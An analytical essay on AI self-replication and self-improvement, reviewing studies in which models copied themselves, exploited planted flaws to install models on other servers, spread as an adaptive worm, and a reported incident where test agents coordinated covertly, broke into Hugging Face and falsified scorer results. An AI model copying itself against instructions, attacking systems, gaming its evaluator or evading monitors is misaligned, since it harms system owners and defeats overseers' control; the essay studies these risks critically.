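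Approval could be given in stages. A regulator could allow a company to train one successor with a fixed amount of computing power, and require new permission before that successor worked on the next. The permission could lapse if a test revealed a dangerous ability or if research began to move faster than expected. Participants in the London session discussed a similar arrangement, in which reaching a specified level of capability would automatically trigger stricter limits or stop development. The campaign's organisers suggest that national authorities should license advanced systems, and that an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency should verify compliance.

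With these additions, an approval rule can deal with authorised self-improvement. The protection then comes from the conditions of approval, which would differ between copying a system and building its successor. A permit to copy might limit the number of instances, name the machines they may use, and require a reliable way to shut them all down. A permit to build a successor might limit the computing power for training and require tests of the new model before it does any research. One law could contain both permits, but an official who had checked that the conditions of one were met would know almost nothing about whether the conditions of the other were.

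A single rule covering both self-replication and self-improvement also makes sense as an alarm for unapproved actions. If an agent copies or retrains itself against instructions, its developer has learned that it can ignore instructions. Either event should lead to an immediate investigation, and it would be foolish to wait for experts to decide which of the two had happened.

However, the same reasoning applies to many other acts. An agent that deletes its activity logs, spends money without permission or disables a monitoring program has also escaped control. Copying and self-improvement deserve special mention because they can make the loss of control harder to reverse. A copy elsewhere may survive a shutdown, and a more able system may be better at avoiding one. But deleting logs or lying to investigators can have a similar effect. The Future Society's report groups self-replication with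 deception and attempts to avoid shutdown on the grounds that people could quickly lose the chance to intervene once a system can secure its own survival. A rule against unauthorised action could therefore include copying and self-improvement, but it would have to be broader than the one in the campaign's example.

### Approval without time to review

An approval rule also assumes that the approver understands the request. Suppose ten engineers review an AI system's proposed changes to the software that trains its successor. Each works eight hours a day, and a proper review takes four hours, so they can handle twenty changes a day. If the system becomes fast enough to propose two hundred a day, they have only 24 minutes for each. As the system improves, its changes may also become too hard to review properly in four hours.

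The company could limit the system to twenty proposals a day, and the approval rule would then hold research to a speed people could follow. It could also check only a sample of the changes, but a sample may miss an important one. Or it could have another AI system review the changes and summarize them for the engineers. The engineers would have no time to check the summary's accuracy, and if the reviewer were a version of the same model, it might share the original's mistakes. The engineers could also approve all two hundred changes without reviewing them.

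Requests to copy are easier for people to keep up with. An agent might ask to start thousands of instances, but the bank in the table can set a maximum in advance, and that maximum does not become harder to understand when the agent gets smarter. There is no equally simple maximum for a research system's ideas. The closest equivalent is probably a standing permission to try any change that raises a test score, which would leave people out of the decisions the rule was supposed to reserve for them.

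This weakens the claim that an inspector can check for permission. The company's records would contain two hundred approvals, each with a name and a time, whether or not anyone had read the changes. Participants in the London session raised the same problem about military AI, where it is hard to verify whether a human operator is merely "rubber-stamping" a model's decisions. An inspector could check how long reviewers spend on each approval or what share of requests they refuse, but a reviewer who refuses nothing may be inattentive or may just be dealing with good proposals. On loss of control, The Future Society reports an expectation that governments and companies would defend superficial oversight as sufficient by arguing that they have to win a race against rivals such as China.

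## Experiments in which AI models copied themselves

Since late 2024, several research groups have tested whether an AI model can make a working copy of itself, and some cite red lines such as the Beijing one as a reason. The groups set different tasks and had different ideas of what an agent must copy. Almost none of the copies were more capable than the system that made them. In the main exception, Anthropic researchers found that copies did better at one task when earlier copies had left them notes.

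### The Fudan experiments

Computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai published the first of these results in December 2024. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 70 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which has 72 billion. Both are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their weights. A model that runs only on its developer's servers could not make an independent copy, because the developer could stop both the original and the copy by switching off the servers.

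The researchers gave each model a scaffold that let it run commands on a computer and prompted it to plan several steps ahead. The system's code and weights were in the folder where it started work. They told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" and did not intervene after that. A trial succeeded if a second, separate system with the same functionality was running at the end. To succeed, the agent had to start a server for the model and a program to send it requests.

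Qwen copied itself in nine of ten trials and Llama in five. Neither model refused. In three trials Llama did not find a way to make a copy, and in one kind of failure it started a dummy server in place of the model. In another failed trial, an agent ended the attempt by shutting down its own model server because of a suspected software conflict.

No copy was more capable than its parent. Each had the same weights and code. Success required only the same functionality, so a better copy would not have scored higher.

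Pan and colleagues also tried two more alarming scenarios. In the first, they inserted code that responded to a shutdown signal by instructing the agent to copy itself before it stopped. In the second, they told the agent to copy itself and tell the copy to do the same. Both scenarios produced successful runs, but in each the researchers had decided in advance that the agent should copy itself.

Three months later, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 32 systems, again with ten trials each. The agent now had to log in to a second virtual machine, transfer its files, install the model and start the agent program. Eleven systems succeeded, including one with 14 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a personal computer. The copies again had to match the original's functionality,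 so this study also gives no example of a copy that surpassed the original.

The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. No system succeeded unless its model scored above 39 on LiveBench, a public test of general ability. Improving a model can therefore make it better at copying itself, but the copy is no more capable than the original.

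In the 2025 study, Pan and colleagues also describe cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task learned that people meant to shut it down and copied itself without explicit instructions. This is more worrying than the inserted code of the first study, but the copy was only another instance of the same model.

### From a second process to an "AI species"

In the opening of the first Fudan paper, Pan and colleagues call successful self-replication without human help "the essential step for AI to outsmart the human beings". They write that in the worst case, the copies would take control of more computers, "form an AI species" and collude against people. These claims go far beyond what they observed, which was an agent copying files and starting programs on machines that researchers had provided.

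For that to happen, the copies would have to get machines that nobody had given them and keep those machines after the owners noticed something wrong. They would need a reason to keep spreading without a researcher telling them to. They would also have to cooperate against people and outsmart them, even though each copy was only as capable as the original model, which the researchers stress ranked well below the leading models of the time.

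The last of these steps is the hardest to fill in. It requires either that a large number of copies amounts to a more intelligent system, which is a separate dispute, or that the copies improve. Pan and colleagues seem to take the improvement from the Asilomar AI Principles, which they describe as a warning that the ability "to self-replicate and self-improve" is sufficient for AI to outsmart humans one day. The relevant principle calls for strict controls but does not make that claim. Their abstract then mentions only self-replication and omits self-improvement, which would explain how a system comes to outsmart humans.

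The word "species" can similarly suggest that copying alone leads to evolution. Living species change because their members differ and some leave more offspring than others. Exact copies do not differ, so selection cannot change the population. A population of agents might begin to evolve if its members altered themselves and passed on the alterations, but neither Fudan study tested for that.

A better argument for the researchers' concern is that an agent that had placed a copy beyond its developer's reach might later improve that copy with nobody checking the result. Copying would then be a way to escape supervision, and it would make sense to treat it as an "early signal for rogue AIs", as the paper also does. But copying still wouldn't be essential for outsmarting people, because a company could build a system that does so without ever copying itself.

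### Separate skills and the question of willingness

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes a more limited claim in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which describes self-replication as one of the abilities a model would need to evade human control. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists the four areas covered by RepliBench, AISI's 2025 benchmark for self-replication, as obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, setting up a model on new computers, and keeping it running there. The paper also reports that in 15 of the benchmark's 20 task families, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

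None of RepliBench's four areas measures improvement. A model could get full marks by moving an unchanged copy of itself from one computer to another indefinitely. Because RepliBench scores each skill separately, it also doesn't produce a complete copy to compare with the original.

In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to set up copies and keep access to the machines. AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself or would try to.

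According to Air and colleagues, AISI's measure of models' ability to replicate themselves rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but the institute saw no spontaneous attempts. Other researchers have provoked attempts by putting models under pressure. In one experiment that Air and colleagues cite, more than half of the models tried to replicate when they had access to a computing cluster and were under operational strain. In another, models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced.

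### Breaking in before copying

The Fudan agents already had access to the machines they copied themselves to. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested whether an agent could break into a machine first. They named a target server in the prompt and instructed the agent to gain control of it through a flaw in a web application, then install a model and its scaffold there. A run succeeded if the newly installed model answered requests.

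Alibaba's Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and OpenAI's GPT models could not copy theirs because they ran on their developers' servers and had no access to the weights files, so the researchers gave them a Qwen model's weights to install.

| Model in control | Weights it installed | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
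| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, first target | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, second target | Its own | 10 of 114 (9%) | 10 of 114 (9%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third stage | Its own | 6 of 94 (6%) | 6 of 421 (1%) |

The highest number in the table, 81%, is the share of runs without a refusal in which Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a weakly protected server and installed another company's model, so it is not a rate of self-replication. The installed model was also worse at this task than Claude, so treating it as Claude's offspring would mean that ability declined from parent to offspring. The same Qwen model, using a different scaffold, succeeded in only 19% of its own attempts on the first target.

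The Qwen models copied themselves, and again no copy became more able than its parent. Air and colleagues write that the copies "mostly retain" the original's abilities. The success rate fell from 19% to 9% and then to 6% at successive stages, but the later servers had different flaws, so the fall doesn't show that the copies had deteriorated.

The researchers also let copies make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland reached a fourth machine in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without further human intervention, and ended only because the researchers stopped it. They had prepared every server, put a different flaw in each target, and made the next target always appear under the same name. Each agent passed the original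 prompt on to its copy, so the chain shows that a copy can follow inherited instructions, but not that a model would decide to spread on its own.

The large improvement in this study occurred between models, as Anthropic developed new ones. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs without refusals. Opus 4.5 reached 16% in November, and Opus 4.6 reached 81% the following February. This agrees with the Fudan result that models get better at copying themselves as developers improve their general capabilities.

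### An AI worm with a shared model

A computer worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next. Ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so administrators can stop one by repairing the flaws it relies on. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built a worm that uses an open-weight model to work out a different attack for each machine.

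They ran it 15 times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. On average it copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. It took about five days to reach half of the network. In some runs it reached a seventh generation, meaning copies seven steps removed from the original.

The worm gained full control of a machine in 44% of attempts and started a copy in 88% of those cases. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the success rate of a full attack at roughly 37% (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*), which he considers high enough to worry about but low enough to make the experiment a useful test for future open-weight models. The 88% rate depended heavily on tools that Guan and colleagues wrote to package the worm and start the copy, because their model kept making mistakes when it installed software. The model dealt with the cases where those tools failed.

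Most of these copies had no model of their own. Only five of the 33 machines represented computers with the graphics processors that a model needs, and copies on the other machines sent their questions to a model elsewhere. To save hardware, the researchers ran the models for the main experiments on a shared pool of processors. In a separate test of whether the worm could also set up the model on a new machine, it succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts. The average of 20.4 therefore mostly counts copies of a scaffold. Copying only a scaffold would not meet any definition of self-replication that requires an agent to reproduce its weights.

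The copies did not acquire better weights, but they occasionally rewrote their own code after a failed attempt or to get around a security control. Guan and colleagues had never told the worm to improve itself. The rewriting was self-modification, and if the new code got past the obstacle, it was also a small improvement for that purpose. The change would matter to later copies only if they inherited the new code and did better with it elsewhere. The main results do not compare rewritten copies with unaltered ones, so they do not show that this happened.

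Because the worm could rewrite its own code, the researchers could not rely on its logs, so they checked the infected machines independently. They also placed the containment controls outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not change them. An agent that can both copy and modify itself is harder to monitor than one that only copies itself, which is a practical reason to consider the two abilities together.

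Later copies also had more information. Each new copy received its parent's list of remaining targets, and all the copies shared the passwords they found. A fifth-generation copy might therefore enter a machine that the first agent could not, because another copy had since found the password. The researchers also supplied public documents about flaws disclosed after the model's training ended, and the worm exploited those flaws in 41 of 67 attempts. In both cases the worm could do more because it had new information, while the model itself stayed the same.

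### Anthropic's household devices

Both the worm and the Palisade agents needed powerful processors for their reasoning. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study of whether small models could replicate using much less powerful processors. It consists of several experiments and a forecast, and news reports did not always distinguish the experiments from the forecast.

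In one hardware experiment, researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Each box cost about $55 and had too little memory to hold the model alone, but together they ran it slowly. In a related test, a nine-billion-parameter model ran on eight of nine types of hardware, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*. These results show that cheap devices can run a model, but not that a model can install itself on them.

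The copying took place on eight cloud computers that Anthropic had set up to behave like Android devices. The researchers planted a worm on one of them and told it to find the others, copy itself to each and set up a working model there. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could carry out individual steps but could not complete the sequence. Anthropic had simplified these tests by removing some of the security steps, according to *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

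Anthropic's researchers measured how quickly small open-weight models had been improving and estimated that one would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They expect such a worm to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. If the number doubled every three days, one infected device would become about a million in two months, as long as there were enough vulnerable devices and nobody removed the worm. Copying itself would not make the model more intelligent.

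Nolan describes one experiment in which later copies did outperform earlier ones. Small models wrote notes for the copies that came after them. The first generation completed the set-up task 45% of the time, and the best later generation completed it 84% of the time. The notes passed on lessons about the task without changing the model's weights. Since a model and its notes are both parts of an agent, this counts as self-improvement, and it happened through copying.

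It is the best experimental support so far for treating the two risks together. A population that copies itself and passes on what it has learned could get better at spreading without anyone training a new model, so a worm that was easy to remove at first might be harder to remove a few weeks later.

But the improvement is narrow and has a ceiling, because no success rate can exceed 100%. For it to be recursive, the notes would also have to make later copies better at finding the next improvement. Some feedback is possible, since a copy that installs itself more reliably may leave more descendants, which may write more notes. This feedback would make the worm better at spreading, but nothing in the reported results suggests that it would make the model better at designing AI systems, which an intelligence explosion requires.

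### Planted flaws and conspicuous transfers

Security specialists have mostly objected to how easy the tests were. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity expert, compared the Palisade test environments to "soft jelly" and noted that the researchers had planted the flaws themselves. He thought the results might look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He accepted that this was probably the first time a model had exploited flaws to copy itself to a new server, but pointed out that malicious software has been copying itself for decades.

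Air and colleagues concede much of this. Each of their servers had one simple flaw, ran no defensive software, and stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. The prompt told the agent which server to attack. They reply that other research is already testing how well models break into systems, and that their own contribution is to study what happens after a break-in. Guan and colleagues also acknowledge that every machine in their network was vulnerable and that none had active defences. They wanted to isolate the worm's ability to reason about a target, and they argue that better models will fail less often.

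These answers are reasonable but limited. The experiments show that a model can complete the whole sequence if the first step is easy enough, but not how often it would find such a step on the internet.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, criticized Anthropic's study more harshly. According to Nolan, he objected that the company's own test software launched the AI programs, that the researchers told the programs to spread, and that the target machines required no login. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed" and said it had still failed to demonstrate the headline. He is right that no small model completed the process, but Anthropic presented self-replication by small models as a forecast. Gulf News reports that the company stressed it had not shown a fully autonomous AI spreading across real household devices. The forecast could still be wrong, because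 it depends on small models continuing to improve at their past rate and on success in a simplified test carrying over to real devices.

The other common objection is file size. O'Reilly said that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every newly hacked machine would be like swinging a ball and chain around a china shop. Watkins, an expert interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, similarly thought that Anthropic's powerful Mythos model currently needed too many resources to replicate. Watkins was more immediately worried about human attackers than about AI systems moving freely across the internet.

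The largest Qwen model in the Palisade tests takes up about 119 gigabytes, so copying it would be conspicuous in an ordinary office. But Air and colleagues argue that large transfers are routine at organisations that work with AI, which are also the most likely to have suitable processors. Their agents varied how they transferred the files, so there was no single pattern to look for. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

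Whether that is fast enough depends on how many targets there are. A population of copies grows only if each one makes, on average, more than one copy before somebody removes it. At a success rate of 19%, a copy would need an average of just over five attempts to produce another. Ten days would be plenty of time for that, but only if the copy could find that many suitable servers. Air and colleagues think finding exploitable servers with the right processors is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

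The file-size objection is weaker against agents that can copy themselves without copying a model. Most copies of the AI worm sent their queries to a model on another machine. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, considers agents that consist mainly of text files and could run wherever they had access to a suitable model. Their copies would be easy to overlook, but they would depend on somebody else's model, and its owner could cut them off.

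### Headlines and measurements

Reporters who covered the first Fudan study mostly described the test correctly, but their headlines went further. The headline of Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* called this "a milestone that has experts terrified". The article reports that the researchers were concerned about some unexpected behaviour, gives the success rates, and notes that the study had not yet been peer reviewed. The headline of BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* also described researchers as terrified, but the article said that the models had only followed orders. An extract on the discussion site SoylentNews includes the BGR writer's conclusion that AI had not reached the point of "copying and evolving on its own". That is accurate, but it treats copying and evolving, which are different developments, as a single point still to be reached.

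Other reports made the study appear to be about improvement. The Czech site Živě.cz, in *AI se umí zduplikovat!* ("AI can duplicate itself!"), wrote that an AI able to duplicate itself behaves like an extremely advanced virus that can improve itself. The writer may have been thinking of how the Fudan agents revised their plans when a command failed, but trying another command does not improve the agent itself.

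The Estonian site Forte made a smaller error, probably in translation. The researchers had written that the agent makes an initial plan "towards self-replication". In Forte's article *Tehisintellekt suudab nüüd ennast kloonida. Eksperdid on mures* ("AI can now clone itself. Experts are worried"), the same sentence uses "eneseparandamine", which means self-repair or self-improvement.

Coverage of the Palisade study was unclear about which model had copied which. Futurism named GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 among the models that researchers had told to copy themselves, then said the successful ones had copied "their" weights, which was true only of the Qwen models. The difference matters for safety because a company can prevent its model from copying itself by protecting the weights, but this doesn't stop the model from installing another one that anyone can download.

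News coverage of Anthropic's study mainly distorted its timing. The forecast concerned small models at the end of 2026, and The Straits Times and Gulf News accordingly kept the word "soon" in their headlines. Mint's headline, *AI Models May No Longer Need Data Centres To Self-Replicate*, left it out, which made the prediction read as a present possibility.

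## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in and press coverage of self-improvement

Researchers ran the replication experiments on machines they had set up for the purpose. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two months later, AI companies were announcing how much of their research AI now did, and journalists had to explain recursive self-improvement to general readers. Some of the journalists also mentioned the break-in.

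### Agents on a message board

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates advanced models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what went wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files over it. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the attacking agents used an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

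Many of these agents had tasks they could not solve. According to OpenAI's technical report, which came out on the same day in August, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they expected an automated scorer to read their records and disqualify them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

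### Copying, changing and improving in the July incident

OpenAI started the agents, and the agents then found one another. More joined the board as OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. The number on the board rose from about 50 in the first few hours to 1,200 as agents discovered a place to talk, though on a graph the rise might look like copies spreading. OpenAI does train its models to start a few helper agents with an official tool, but the agents on the board were working on separate tasks and communicated outside that tool.

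Neither OpenAI nor METR lists copied weights among its findings. OpenAI's account mentions weights because the company locked them away after the incident. The agents did run a small program on Hugging Face's servers to relay their commands, but it controlled the servers remotely and was not another instance of the agent. The lack of a finding does not rule out copying, because none of the seven questions METR set out to answer was about copying, and METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

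The incident still matters for self-replication. The main objection to the Palisade experiments was that the researchers had planted the flaws. That objection does not apply to the July agents, which broke into Hugging Face's production systems, ran commands on 41 servers and gained full control of at least one machine. An agent would need similar access to copy itself onto someone else's computer. It would then have to move a model there and keep it running, and neither investigation reports those steps.

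Some agents tampered with their own scaffolds, the software that carries out their commands. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined contain results falsified this way. The purpose of this self-modification was to deceive the scorer. METR found only small tests of the technique and no agent that used it to finish a task.

METR thinks that even a very long-running agent of similar ability, working alone, would probably not have reached some of the milestones that the agents reached as a group. For example, to learn what the scorer did after an agent submitted its work, one agent had to end its run and leave behind a script that reported to the others. But the agents never found a general way past the scorer, and METR admits that it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped them and how much it distracted them. Neither report describes any agent improving a model's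 weights.

OpenAI had changed the weights earlier, during training. When it reviewed the training runs, it found that agents had occasionally set up improvised communication channels and that training had reinforced this habit. Agents had also earned rewards for finishing tasks by getting into parts of the system they were not supposed to use, and this behaviour became more common as training went on. This is a kind of feedback loop, since each successful trick made later tricks more likely. But OpenAI ran the training, and the loop strengthened a tendency to break rules, which is weak evidence about whether the model could design a better model.

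Later agents also benefited from the work of earlier ones. On 9 July the agent that had started the board handed its notes to another agent, which had the same task and a much larger budget. METR calls the second agent a "successor", but OpenAI had launched it in the ordinary way, and it was not a better model built by the first agent. Ten days later, agents using a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems. Like the notes in Anthropic's household-device experiment, this material gave later agents a head start. It helped them break into that particular system, but it would not help an agent with AI research.

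### From one capability to another in the Axios explainer

On 22 September, Axios published *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026), an explainer that defines recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a model's ability to "build better versions of itself without human guidance". A model could do that without copying itself or attacking anyone.

The article's one-line online description gives a different impression: "Recent cyber threats rattling the AI world hint at RSI." This treats breaking into computers as a hint of building better models. Axios had drawn another lesson from the same events a month earlier. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on whether companies' test environments and safeguards could keep up with models that are good at finding security flaws.

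The body of the explainer discusses Hugging Face among the ways RSI could lead to disaster. Scribner mentions the theory that an advanced system might resist modification if staying in operation helped it reach its goals, and adds that researchers saw signs of this in the Hugging Face agents. This shifts the discussion from an ability, self-improvement, to a motive, self-preservation. A system could resist modification without being able to improve itself, or improve itself and still accept every correction its developer makes.

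METR's findings also fit this motive poorly. The agents tried to falsify their records and get around automated security checks, but many of them also agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs or make them fail their tasks, because the results would help the other agents. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little of their budget left and pressured those who were reluctant. METR found very little reasoning about how to avoid human detection, although it warns that its automated searches could have missed some.

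Scribner next raises the concern that self-improving systems "capable of copying themselves" would compete, and that those best at acquiring money and computing power would have the advantage. The definition at the top of the article does not include copying, so Scribner has again shifted from one capability to another. This shift is more careful, however, because Scribner names both abilities and presents the outcome as a possibility. The combination makes sense because self-improvement would supply the variation that the exact copies in the Fudan experiments lacked.

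This competition requires systems to obtain their own resources. If a company trains each successor in its own data centre, the company decides which model gets the computing power and which one to retire. Recursive self-improvement could advance considerably under those conditions without copies competing for survival.

Scribner finally turns from one model's bad behaviour to that of its descendants, citing research in which unwanted traits passed from one model to another through training data. This is relevant to RSI because a model that helps to build its successor may supply some of that data. After the break-in, OpenAI stopped training models derived from the one that had led the attack, evidently because it took a similar possibility seriously.

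Scribner also writes that crossing the RSI threshold is not dangerous in itself, and that people fear it in combination with rogue agents and a lack of human control. He cites critics who see the companies' figures more as a sign of automated coding than of approaching doom, and notes that some people in the industry attribute the recent incidents to the companies' own conduct. He says twice that RSI has not arrived. The full account is therefore fairly balanced, but readers who see only the description are told that the break-ins are early signs of RSI.

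### Two explainers that keep to successors

Associated Press reporters Kaitlyn Huamani and Barbara Ortutay explained the same term a few days earlier. Their article, which the Los Angeles Times ran as *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, describes models that improve themselves and build their successors. It does not mention self-copying or the Hugging Face incident. Fortune published the same report as *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). Its headline is still about self-improvement but is more alarming, quoting the physicist Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who called full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

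Huamani and Ortutay note a different ambiguity, which is that some companies count any contribution by AI to improving models as RSI, while others require the AI to do the work fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, tells them that a kind of RSI has been under way for years, because developers use each generation of models to write code for the next. RSI is therefore already here, but only by the broad definition. A reader who misses this could easily take a company's claim about RSI in the broad sense as evidence of the fully autonomous kind.

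Aguirre explains the danger by saying that research speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people. This is true of automation in general, but it leaves out the recursive part. Replacing human researchers with machines speeds up research only until there are no humans left to replace. After that, research keeps speeding up only if the gains from better AI outpace the rising difficulty of the research.

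In the Harvard Gazette interview, Jonathan Zittrain likewise explains RSI as a line of descendants and treats the break-in as a separate matter. The interviewer cites the break-in as a sign that current models can cause a lot of trouble, though not yet a human catastrophe. Zittrain adds that the agents exceeded their limits in surprising ways, particularly when they faced impossible problems. He distinguishes "vertical" uncertainty, which would come from later systems that look different from the ones that produced them, from "horizontal" uncertainty, which would come from systems influencing one another by communicating. A developer cannot easily test for horizontal uncertainty by examining a single model before release.

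Zittrain does connect the two, suggesting that the uncertainty would grow if systems could change their own weights in response to messages from other systems. The July agents changed their plans in response to messages, but their weights were the same after a run as before it.

The *Gazette*'s introduction also jumps from AI that builds its successor to a future in which machines remove people with bioweapons or an attack on infrastructure, without explaining why they would. When the interviewer asks about this, Zittrain says some researchers worry less about hostility than about systems with their own projects that people happen to obstruct.

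Three explainers are too few to show how the press generally treats the subject. That would require a systematic sample of articles, and preferably a test of how readers understood them.

### Whether the break-in hints at RSI

The line in the Axios description can be defended. For several days the agents divided up work, ran experiments and passed on their results without a person directing them, and AI research requires the same skills. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents, traits that would also be useful in a laboratory. A journalist could reasonably tell readers that models able to organise such an attack may soon be able to organise a research project.

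That would make the break-in weak evidence of how close RSI is. ExploitGym does not test whether a model can design and train a better one, and the agents' projects were about fooling a scorer. Scribner and the Associated Press reporters both include measurements of how much AI research the models already do, which are much more direct evidence.

The break-in provides stronger evidence about how safely a company could automate its research. Building one model after another requires a reliable way to judge whether each new model is better and whether it is safe. The July agents put most of their collective effort into deceiving what they thought was judging them. If a company had similar agents build and test their own successors, the agents might falsify the results, and the company could choose a worse or more dangerous model.

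METR's investigators ran into a milder version of this problem. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, the reviewing agent failed to make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no outright lies, but could not rule out that the model had misled them.

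One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. Readers who take it as a warning of RSI in particular could look for the wrong signs, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, spreading to other computers or joining up with other agents. RSI through approved research on a company's own machines might show none of these.

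The July agents needed no self-improvement to get into Hugging Face. Someone who thinks break-ins are a symptom of RSI may make the opposite mistake, taking the statement that RSI has not arrived as reassurance that serious break-ins also lie in the future. The signs that preceded the July attack were more familiar. On 27 June, OpenAI received an alert about unusual network activity, and its staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using an improvised message board. The staff member on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents overloaded an internal software service, and responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, four days before the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers.

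## Many copies compared with a smarter system

METR's investigators thought that the roughly 1,200 agents on the July message board achieved some things as a group that one long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have. If they are right, enough copies of a system might amount to a more intelligent one, depending on what "more intelligent" means. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three meanings in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

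### Collective, speed and quality superintelligence

*Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), a paper on deliberately limiting what AI systems can do, quotes Bostrom's definitions of three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

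Bostrom's simplest example of speed is a whole brain emulation, a software simulation of a human brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces the passage. An emulation running 10,000 times faster than a brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom writes that if a friend dropped a teacup, the faster-thinking observer could watch it fall for several hours and order a replacement in the meantime. (At 10,000 times normal speed, a one-metre fall would seem to last about an hour and a quarter.) Faster thinking would not make the new cup arrive sooner or shorten work that depends on outside events, such as following patients for years after a drug trial.

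A summary from the Lifeboat Foundation gives firms, academic communities, countries and humankind as a whole as examples of collective intelligence. Such groups can solve problems that divide into parts people can work on at the same time and check separately, such as building a space shuttle or running a hamburger franchise. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* notes that Bostrom reserves the term collective *superintelligence* for hypothetical systems much more powerful than today's human groups. By that definition, a million copies of a model that worked together about as well as a large company would not be a collective superintelligence, even though they would outperform any individual.

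Bostrom explains quality by comparing people with other animals. A thousand chimpanzees working together cannot understand a contract that one lawyer can. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for an online reading group on the book, he cites the skills of isolated hunter-gatherer bands as evidence that human achievements owe more to better brains than to belonging to a huge society. He acknowledges in a footnote that this evidence is hard to interpret, since even an isolated band inherits knowledge from many earlier generations. If part of what looks like quality is accumulated knowledge, copies that shared everything they learned could gain some of that apparent quality.

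Bostrom also thinks that each form could eventually lead to the others. A large collective might design a better mind, and that mind might then design faster hardware. In his terms, the three forms differ in "direct reach", meaning the tasks each does well by itself, but have the same "indirect reach" once each can build the others. This is a serious reason to worry about large numbers of copies, but it applies only if the copies can do the design work together, which copies of a spam filter, for example, could not. It also leaves open how long the work would take.

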